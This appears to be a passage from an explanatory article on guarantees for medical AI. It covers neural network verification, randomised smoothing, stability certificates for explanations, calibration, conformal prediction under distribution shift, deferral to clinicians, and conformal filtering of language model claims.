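The function max(0, z) is the ReLU, the activation function that most verifiers handle best. When both patches have a brightness of 1, m = 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, so the network predicts a fracture. We then allow each brightness to vary by up to 0.3.

1. Each input lies between 0.7 and 1.3.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.4 and 2.6, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between −0.6 and 0.6.
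3. After the ReLU, h₁ lies between 1.4 and 2.6, and h₂ between 0 and 0.6.
4. The output m is therefore at least 1.4 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.2.

This bound is negative, so it does not rule out a changed prediction. In fact the prediction cannot change, because the lowest value m can reach is 0.4. The bound is too low because step 4 combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which cannot occur together. The smallest h₁ requires both patches to be at 0.7, while the largest h₂ requires the first patch to be at 1.3.

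Convex relaxation avoids part of this error. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter developed an influential version in 2018. It replaces the bent graph of each undecided ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it. For h₂, the top edge of the triangle is the line (x₁ − x₂ + 0.6)/2, so h₂ can be no larger than that. Substituting this into the output gives

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 0.6)/2 − 1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.3

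The right-hand side is smallest when both patches are at 0.7, where it equals 0.1. Because this minimum is positive, the network will predict a fracture for every perturbation of up to 0.3. The table shows the same calculation for other perturbation sizes.

| Perturbation size ε | Lower bound from intervals | Lower bound from relaxation | True minimum of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
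| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Finding the lowest output that all the triangles allow is a linear program, which takes too long to solve for every image when the network is large. Wong and Kolter used its dual, a second optimisation problem in which any permitted solution gives a valid lower bound. They could compute a good solution in a single backward pass through the network, which was fast enough to use during training to improve the bounds. Their classifier for handwritten digits had a provable error rate below 5.8 percent under any perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel.

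Training can also make up for cruder bounds. Kohli and colleagues report that, contrary to researchers' expectations, networks trained with interval bounds had lower provable error rates than the best earlier methods on two image datasets.

Other verifiers use zonotopes, which keep track of the terms that quantities share. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) repeats an example from 2018 in which x₁ = 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b and x₂ = 2 + 0.5a + 0.5c, where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. Intervals put 2x₁ − x₂ between −3 and 3, while the zonotope narrows this to between −2 and 2 because part of the shared term a cancels.

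### Complete verifiers and the 2026 contest

All of these methods are sound but incomplete. Whatever they prove is true, but they can fail to prove a true property, as both do at ε = 0.4 in the table. A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time, usually by splitting the problem. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and m = 2x₂ − 1. If x₁ is smaller, then h₂ = 0 and m = x₁ + x₂ − 1. In both cases m is at least 0.2, which proves the property.

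Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 100 of them could produce 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Good verifiers avoid checking most of these individually by computing bounds for groups of cases and splitting only the groups that remain undecided. But the problem is NP-hard, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks therefore usually give up completeness.

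*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools in an annual contest that measures progress in the field. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines relaxation with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

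The largest network in the contest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which is large by the standards of medical imaging. The winner proved all 18 of its properties, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Architecture also affects the difficulty. The contest included two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and for perturbations of 1/255 the winner proved only 123 of their 200 properties within the 100-second limit. Transformers multiply activations together and normalise them, and these operations are harder to bound than a ReLU.

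Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but this result is hard to trust. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases for which an attack found a counterexample, so the contest had little chance of catching a false proof on this benchmark. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

Verifiers can also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds every number, so a result very close to the decision boundary may not hold on a real computer. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

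Such limits are much harder to prove for large language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a proof is feasible only if someone can describe the set of inputs by a rule, such as a grammar. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtained certificates for attention in single layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. These certificates set limits on one step of the computation, but not on the model's answer.

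### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted perturbation changes the answer. For the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained image classifiers with recent methods designed to make proofs easier. He then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each. The table gives the results for the narrower of two network designs.

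| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Classifiers trained without such a constraint exceed 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Protection against changes of 2/255, which are barely visible, therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and protection against 8/255 lowers it by nearly forty. Widening the first network raised its ordinary accuracy to 85.4 percent but lowered its certified accuracy to 60.3 percent, at least partly because the verifier timed out on 14 percent of the images.

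This is a poor trade-off for most hospitals. Few people have a reason to tamper with an X-ray, and a model that loses ten points of accuracy would probably harm more patients through ordinary mistakes than the certificate protects. Certification is easier to justify where somebody might gain from an attack, as with insurance claims.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a network of any size because it never looks inside. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard analysis in 2019. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and p is the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. With two classes, the answer of this smoothed classifier cannot change for any perturbation whose length is less than

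R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution's cumulative function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 because a normal variable is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90 percent of the time. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64.

The formula comes from asking which network would be easiest to fool. Among all networks that give the common answer with probability p, the worst is one whose decision boundary is flat and lies directly across the path of the perturbation. Noise crosses a flat boundary with probability 1 − p if the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away. A shorter perturbation does not reach it, so more than half of the noisy copies still get the original answer. With more than two classes, the radius is

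R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers.

A radius of 0.64 limits the combined change across the whole image, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard colour photograph, each value can change by about 0.0017, less than half the step between adjacent brightness levels on a screen with 256 levels.

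Nobody can compute p exactly, so users estimate it from samples, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, which takes a hundred times as much computation, the radius is 1.91, only about 50 percent larger.

Increasing σ also enlarges the radius, as long as the network can still recognise the noisy images. The noise hides fine detail first, which is a particular concern in medicine. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 percent at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 percent by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification. Both figures describe the smoothed classifier, so a hospital would have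 the guarantee only if it used that classifier, which runs the network thousands of times per image.

### Explanations that adding features cannot overturn

The same idea applies to explanations. Suppose LIME or SHAP scores the patches of an image, and a user takes the top quarter of them as the explanation. If those patches account for the prediction, revealing a few more should not change it, but it often does. In one example, a network classified a photograph as a loggerhead sea turtle and gave the same answer when shown only the patches LIME selected. Adding three more patches changed the answer to "coral reef".

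Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, turned this into a property that one can prove. Write f(E) for the prediction when the model receives only the features in the set E and the rest are blank. The explanation E is stable with radius r, a condition later called hard stability, if

f(E ∪ A) = f(E) for every set A of at most r other features

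Checking this directly is rarely practical. If an image has 196 patches and the explanation contains 49 of them, 147 are left to add. There are 529,544 ways to add up to three of these, and about 10¹⁵ ways to add up to ten.

Multiplicative smoothing, or MuS, makes a proof possible by changing the classifier. It keeps each feature with probability λ, blanks the rest, and averages the model's output over many such random masks. Adding one feature to the input matters only when the mask keeps that feature, which happens with probability λ, and the output is a probability, so it can then change by at most 1. The average therefore changes by at most λ. If r features are added, the probability of the top class can fall by at most λr and that of the runner-up can rise by at most λr, so the prediction stays the same as long as

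r ≤ (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes, given the explanation alone. With λ = 1/4, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the limit is 1.6, so the guarantee covers one added patch.

Ordinary Gaussian smoothing would not work here because adding noise to a mask can partly restore features that the explanation leaves out, giving the model information from them.

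An exact average over independent masks would require 2ⁿ runs for n features. Xue and colleagues avoid this by using masks that depend on one another. Each feature is still kept with probability λ, the only condition required for the proof. Because there are only 64 different masks, 64 runs give the exact average. Unlike Gaussian smoothing, MuS therefore gives a guarantee with no sampling error.

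But its guarantees are small. Since p₁ − p₂ cannot exceed 1, the radius is at most 1/(2λ), or two patches for λ = 1/4 and four for λ = 1/8. At λ = 1/8, the model receives on average only 8 of an image's 64 patches, and fewer when the input is just the explanation. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet50, an older type of image network. Xue and colleagues describe this loss as small, but the same group called the trade-off severe in a paper two years later.

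The true radii may be much larger than the certified ones. When Xue and colleagues attacked the explanations, many withstood additions covering up to half of the image. But a failed attack does not prove stability, so the true radii lie somewhere between the certified values and those the attacks suggest.

### Estimating how often an explanation holds

That later paper relaxes the requirement. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, define soft stability by the stability rate, the share of possible additions that leave the prediction unchanged:

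τᵣ = P( f(E ∪ A) = f(E) )

Here A is drawn uniformly at random from all sets of at most r other features. The stability certification algorithm (SCA) draws N such sets, runs the model on each, and computes the share of runs in which the prediction stayed the same. SCA does not smooth the model, so the result applies to the original model.

The number of runs follows from the same inequality that ARES uses for chains of reasoning. If

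N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true rate. In this formula ε is the permitted error in the rate, not the size of a perturbation. For ε = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. The experiments in the paper used ε = δ = 0.1 and 150 runs, so their rates may be off by ten percentage points.

Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate for hard stability, which applies when the prediction stays the same in every run. It requires

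N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = δ = 0.05 this is 58.4, so 59 runs suffice. If more than 5 percent of the possible additions changed the prediction, the chance that 59 random additions would all leave it unchanged would be less than 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049.

The name "hard" is misleading, because this certificate limits the chance that a random addition changes the prediction but does not rule out that some additions do. With 147 patches to choose from and a radius of three, 5 percent of the possible additions is more than 26,000.

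The difference matters most when one patch is decisive. Suppose adding the corner with a hospital tag always reverses the diagnosis, and nothing else does. Only about 2 percent of the additions of up to three patches include that corner, so the stability rate is 98 percent. The explanation has about a 30 percent chance of passing all 59 runs, and the resulting certificate would be correct, since 2 percent is below 5 percent. A MuS certificate with a radius of one would rule this situation out for the smoothed model. A careful user could also check for it alongside SCA by running the original model 147 times, adding a different single patch each time.

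Jin and colleagues compared SCA and MuS on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets. SCA gave informative rates for far larger additions than MuS, whose guarantees extend no further than 1/(2λ). For photographs, they compared explanation methods with additions of up to 100 of the 196 patches. On tweets, MuS was sometimes competitive for small additions, but only with very heavy smoothing. SCA's gains come partly from proving less, since it estimates how many additions are harmless, while MuS guarantees that all additions within its radius are. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical certificate may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

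The stability rate is probably most useful for comparing explanations. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selections of patches. MuS certificates hardly distinguished the methods. For the language model, the differences were small even with SCA.

Light smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues prove that if their theory guarantees a stability rate of at least 80 percent for the original model, it guarantees at least 90 percent after smoothing with λ = 0.5. The theorem assumes that smoothing doesn't change how far the output must move to change the prediction. But smoothing can bring the top two classes closer together, so the real improvement may be smaller.

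### Writing down the right property

A certificate covers only changes that somebody has described mathematically, and most changes in a hospital have no such description. Nobody has a formula for the images next year's scanner will produce, or for how pneumonia looks in a patient who cannot sit upright. Kohli and colleagues list stating correct behaviour precisely as one of the main open problems.

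Some of the contest's benchmarks attempt more realistic changes, and they show how hard this is. One covers movement of a robot's camera, but only over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate slanted handwritten digits, so its proofs apply only to images that this network can produce. A proof about realistic changes to chest X-rays would likewise depend on a generator such as RoentMod, including its tendency to enlarge hearts.

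A third benchmark contains small classifiers for questions to chatbots, some of them medical. Its designers reworded each question in many ways, converted every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the versions. The winning verifier proved that the classification was constant in 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Both results are hard to interpret, because a counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no actual sentence, and a patient may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box covered by a proof.

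Some small changes to an image should change the model's prediction. In a retinal photograph, for example, a microaneurysm might occupy ten pixels and differ from its surroundings by 0.1 in each of the three colour channels. Erasing it is a perturbation of length √(30 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.55, which is within the radius of 0.64 from the earlier example. A certificate with that radius would therefore prove that the model gives the same diagnosis with and without the lesion. An eye specialist could consider this a serious fault, even though an engineer might count it as robustness.

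Certificates also do not show whether a model relies on sound evidence or a shortcut. A bone-age model that relies only on the hospital tag may be easier to certify than one that relies on the faint edges of growth plates, because changing each pixel by 2/255 leaves a bright tag legible. If the model's explanation consists of the tag, adding any amount of anatomy to it will not change the prediction, so the explanation is also hard stable at every radius.

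Proofs are more promising for models that use tables of patient data, because doctors can state some of the properties they want. In the 2026 contest, the winner proved all 194 properties of a set of networks for databases and video streaming. Some of these properties required the output to rise whenever a particular input rose. A doctor could similarly require that a pneumonia model never give a patient with asthma a lower risk than an otherwise identical patient without it. A verifier could check this for every combination of age, heart rate and other features within chosen limits, including combinations that no patient in the records had. This check would have exposed the asthma rule in the neural networks of the 1990s. But the team rejected those networks because it feared similar rules that nobody had thought of, and a verifier can check only properties that someone has written down.

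## Statistical guarantees on error rates

Even when nobody can write down a property to verify, a hospital may have past cases with known answers. It can count a model's errors on those cases to bound the model's future error rate, as long as future patients resemble past ones. Unlike a worst-case certificate, this bound allows some errors and does not indicate which patients they will affect.

### What a predicted probability means

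Many models report a probability, such as a 70 percent risk of sepsis. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens:

P( Y = 1 | f(X) = p ) = p for every p

Among all the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 70 percent risk of sepsis, 70 percent develop it. To measure calibration, researchers sort test cases into bins by predicted probability and compare each bin's average prediction with its actual rate of disease. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

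ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | actual rate in bin b − average prediction in bin b |

Suppose a model gives 300 patients a sepsis risk of 10 percent and another 100 a risk of 70 percent, and 30 patients in the first group and 55 in the second develop sepsis. The gaps between predicted and observed risk are 0 and 0.15, and weighting them by group size gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0375. The model has a low ECE even though it overstates the risk by 15 percentage points for the patients doctors are most likely to treat.

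Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, as Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out cases.

A calibrated model can still be useless for decisions about individuals. In the pneumonia records from the 1990s, 11 percent of the patients died. A model that gave every patient an 11 percent risk would be perfectly calibrated on those records, but it would not help a doctor decide whom to admit. Less extreme models have a milder form of this problem. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 70 percent, half of them may have a risk of 95 percent and the other half 45 percent, because they differ in something the model ignores. The prediction then matches the group's average risk but is off by 25 percentage points for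 each patient.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, works even with badly calibrated probabilities. It returns a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and some labelled cases that played no part in training. For a model that sorts hand X-rays into age groups, with 99 such cases and a target of 90 percent, it works as follows:

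1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model's output badly. The standard choice is s(x, y) = 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the model's probability for age group y.
2. Compute the score of the correct age group for each of the 99 calibration X-rays.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q. Here n is the number of calibration cases, α is the permitted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Since 100 × 0.9 = 90, q is the 90th smallest score.
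4. For a new X-ray, return every age group whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.8, the set contains every age group with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives four age groups probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 for an X-ray, the set contains the first two. If it gives one group a probability of 0.93, the set contains only that group. If it spreads its probability evenly over six groups, none of them reaches 0.2 and the set is empty.

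The proof that these sets reach 90 percent requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. In the words of *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), the new case then has "no special status". If no two scores are equal, the score of its true age group is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true group exactly when that score is at most q, which happens exactly when it is among the lowest 90 of the 100. Therefore

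P( Y ∈ C(X) ) = 90/100 = 0.9

Ties can only increase this probability. The argument requires no assumptions about the model, so even a model that gave every age group a random score would get the same guarantee. However, its sets would contain about nine tenths of the age groups, which is too many to be useful. Coverage therefore does not measure how good a model is, and researchers who report it should also report the size of the sets.

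The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. A hospital has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one gives a threshold that is too low. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives how much coverage varies between calibration sets. With 99 cases, the true coverage will be between about 83 and 95 percent in 95 percent of hospitals. With 999 cases, the range narrows to about 88 to 92 percent. The theorem also holds with only nine cases, where q is the largest score, but about 13 percent of hospitals would then have a true coverage below 80 percent. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use calibration sets that are too small.

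### Coverage is an average over patients

The guarantee is also marginal, which means that it holds on average over all patients. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95 percent of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the total, and for 70 percent of the rest. Overall coverage is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

so the guarantee holds, although the second group has six times as many errors per patient.

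Real differences can be much larger. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions of death in intensive care, using 106,488 records from 82 US hospitals. With one standard type of model, overall coverage was 89.5 percent, against a target of 90 percent. But among patients who died, only 16.1 percent had a prediction set that included death. Fewer than 11 percent of patients died, so a method can come close to its target by predicting that nearly everyone will survive.

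The model's calibration affected which patients the prediction sets covered. When You et al. divided or multiplied all the predicted odds of death by four and recalculated the thresholds, the ranking of patients and the overall coverage barely changed. However, coverage of the patients who died changed to 2.4 percent after dividing and 59.3 percent after multiplying. Conformal prediction can therefore correct the overall error rate of a badly calibrated model, but it does not control which patients the errors affect.

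Users sometimes mistake the average for a promise to each patient. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) criticises a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommended uncertainty estimates as a way to give reliable advice to every individual patient. That would require conditional coverage:

P( Y ∈ C(X) | X = x ) ≥ 0.9 for every x

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, start from the known result that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee an error rate for patients with exactly the same feature values as a new patient. If the features include a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure to many decimal places, the calibration set almost certainly contains no such patient. Patients in a tiny region around those values could behave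 differently from everyone else without the calibration data showing it. To guard against every such possibility, a method must return trivial sets, such as an infinitely wide interval for a predicted age.

A hospital can get a guarantee for groups that it names in advance. So-called Mondrian methods compute a separate threshold from each group's own calibration cases, which gives

P( Y ∈ C(X) | group g ) ≥ 0.9

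for every group. This requires enough labelled cases in each group. With eight or fewer, the position that the rule gives for a 90 percent target is one past the largest score, so the method has to return every possible answer.

Groups can also be defined by the true outcome, with a separate threshold for each candidate answer. A study by You and colleagues grouped patients by both outcome and predicted risk, which raised coverage of the patients who died from 16.1 to 90.8 percent. The earlier sets had looked precise mainly because they left out death. With the new grouping, however, 63.7 percent of all patients got a set containing both survival and death, which gives a doctor no information.

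### Tests at new hospitals

Exchangeability fails if the new patients differ from the calibration patients, even if only the mix of patients has changed. In the earlier example, if the group with 70 percent coverage grows from a fifth to half of all patients, overall coverage falls to 82.5 percent, even though nothing has changed within either group.

Weighting can correct for some shifts. It counts each calibration case in proportion to

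w(x) = (frequency of x at the new hospital) / (frequency of x in the calibration data)

Suppose portable X-rays make up 10 percent of the calibration data but 40 percent of the images at the new hospital. When the method computes the threshold, it then gives each portable X-ray a weight of 4 and each of the remaining images a weight of 2/3. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) recommends such weights for brain scans from several sites, where scanners differ in field strength and settings.

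The correction assumes that someone can estimate the weights and that the same image would have the same diagnosis at either hospital. It cannot help with a scanner whose images resemble nothing in the calibration data, because there are no similar examples to give more weight.

Several recent medical studies measured coverage on data from other sites. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease on hospital records from a different source. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied four conformal methods to pancreatic cancer samples from a new group of patients. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recomputed the threshold on 1,000 labelled images from the new site before measuring coverage.

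| Task | Target coverage | Coverage on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 90% | 22–25% |
| Subtype of pancreatic cancer | 95% | 78–85% |
| Death in intensive care | 90% | 89.5% overall, 16.1% of deaths |
| Type of white blood cell, with a local threshold | 95%, 90% and 80% | 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% |

Nothing in the kidney models' outputs indicated a problem. One model returned a single answer for each patient, which looks decisive, but about three quarters of those answers were wrong. In the pancreatic study, one method reached 84.7 percent both with and without weighting for the shift.

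The kidney study recommends tracking coverage as a warning sign, since a fall from 97 to 22 percent shows that the model is outside its range. But the hospital needs the true diagnoses to compute coverage, and they may arrive months later. Checking only whether the inputs have changed is quicker but less informative. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction tasks on tabular data from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage afterwards ranged from 12 to 100 percent, but standard tests detected a shift in every task, including those where coverage had not fallen.

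The blood cell result suggests that calibrating again with local cases is a better remedy. This restores exchangeability as long as the hospital's patients and equipment then stay the same. It also produces sets that better reflect the model's uncertainty. At the 95 percent level, no set at the original site contained more than one cell type, while 6.4 percent did at the new one. Recalibration required 1,000 labelled images.

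Even local calibration can look better than it is if an evaluation pools several hospitals. If the target is 90 percent coverage, a hospital with 80 percent and another of the same size with 100 percent meet it exactly when pooled. You et al. found this effect in their own method, which sets separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement. On pooled data, the method reduced the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90 percent for all three models tested. Within individual hospitals, the improvement was smaller for all three, and for one model the method was estimated to increase the deviation, though that reversal could be due to chance.

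### Limiting the share of a tumour that a model misses

A prediction set is either right or wrong, but many medical errors come in degrees. A model that outlines a tumour might miss 2 percent of its pixels or 60 percent. Conformal risk control limits the average of such a loss. The model gives each pixel a probability of being tumour, and the method marks every pixel whose probability is at least τ. A lower τ misses less of the tumour but marks more healthy tissue. The method chooses the highest τ for which

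[ Σᵢ missedᵢ(τ) + 1 ] / (n + 1) ≤ α

where missedᵢ(τ) is the share of the tumour missed in calibration image i. The extra 1 stands for the new patient and assumes the worst, a tumour missed entirely. For exchangeable images, the expected share missed in a new image is then at most α. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration images, the average share missed in those images can be no more than 9.91 percent. At least nine images are necessary, because with fewer the extra 1 alone exceeds the limit.

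*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) tested this on images of polyps in the gut, using 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.87 percent, just under the 10 percent limit, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The images came from several collections, but the random splits mixed them, so the experiment did not test the method on images from a new hospital.

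The model marks some healthy pixels to stay under the limit, and training can reduce how many. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) included the limit in the training objective of a polyp model, which cut the false positive rate by 23 to 42 percent on average, depending on the chosen limit.

This guarantee is also an average. A method that outlines nine polyps perfectly and misses the tenth entirely has an average loss of 10 percent, the same as a method that misses 10 percent of the pixels in every polyp. The missed polyp may be far worse for a patient, so a hospital might do better to limit the share of polyps missed rather than the share of pixels missed.

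### Passing hard cases to a specialist

The blood cell study proposes letting the model handle cases where its prediction set contains one answer, while a pathologist reviews every empty or ambiguous set. But with 90 percent coverage, fewer than 90 percent of the single answers may be right. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get one answer and 40 get a set listing every possible answer. The large sets always contain the right answer, so all ten errors fall among the 60 single answers, and only 83 percent of those are correct. A hospital that wants a limit on automated errors has to calibrate specifically for single-answer cases.

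Abstention also depends on calibration within each disease. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that if a model is overconfident about rare conditions, abstention can harm patients who have them, even when the average calibration error is small.

Another approach, learning to defer, trains a second model to decide who should read each case. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested this on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right 92.0 percent of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9 percent and the radiologists with AI 92.3 percent. Choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist gave 92.0 percent, the same as the AI alone. Adding a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's reading, raised accuracy to 97.5 percent while sending 38.2 percent of readings to people.

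This is a large gain, but the test was small and the reported figure is the best of many designs. Sun and colleagues also combined the radiologists' readings into one, since no single radiologist had read every image. Their router did as well when it was given only the condition in question as when it was also given the image, so it had apparently learned which conditions each reader was good at rather than which patients were hard to diagnose.

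Simulations like this one assume that doctors decide the same way after a model abstains as they would without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. Each clinician decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. The model's prediction was wrong for some causes, and the clinicians saw either that prediction or a message that the model "defers to you".

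| On the predictions selected for withholding | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had confirmed in advance that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this condition. They also used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the model abstained on every wrong prediction, whereas a real system would miss some.

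### Filtering the claims of a language model

A language model's answer can contain many claims, some true and some false. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to remove the doubtful ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe the steps:

1. Collect calibration questions, have the model answer them, and split each answer into separate claims.
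2. Give every claim a confidence score, and check which claims are true.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that removes all its false claims.
4. Sort these cutoffs and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, as before.
5. For a new question, delete every claim that scores no higher than this cutoff and join the rest into an answer.

The ranking argument then gives

P( every remaining claim is true ) ≥ 1 − α

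Mohri and Hashimoto reported guarantees of 80 to 90 percent while keeping most of the original text. But an empty answer counts as correct under these guarantees, because it contains no false claims. Suppose the claim with the highest confidence score is false in 15 percent of answers. A confidence cutoff can make those answers correct only by deleting every claim. To reach 90 percent, it must empty at least a third of them, and it will also delete many true claims from other answers. Chen and colleagues found that filtered answers were often empty or useless at high target levels.

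They also found that the guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the calibration questions or when misleading material was present. The choice of scoring method mattered less than one might expect. Small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

The guarantee also depends on how the calibration claims are labelled true or false. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, after comparing its labels with people's, so strictly their guarantee concerns claims that GPT-5-nano would label true. For medical answers, specialists would have to check these claims, or at least a sample. As with diagnoses, the limit applies to an average over questions, so a model may do much worse on rare diseases. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues whose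 guarantees hold for separate groups of questions.

A system can adjust its cutoff as it goes if someone reports after each answer whether it was right. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested such a method on streams of questions that switched between general knowledge and medical exams. The error rate stayed close to its target, although the method became less efficient after a switch to medicine. The method depends on prompt feedback, which is rarely available for patients' questions.

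### Do prediction sets improve decisions?

A set of answers that contains the truth may not help people decide. In a randomised trial by Cresswell and colleagues, members of the public identified objects in photographs, emotions in comments and types of names in sentences. Some saw the model's top three answers, and others saw conformal sets with the same coverage but only 1.7 to 2.5 answers on average. People were more accurate with the conformal sets on all three tasks. On the emotions task, they were right 59.1 percent of the time with conformal sets and 55.4 percent with the top three answers. But the model's first choice on that task was right 67.2 percent of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it.

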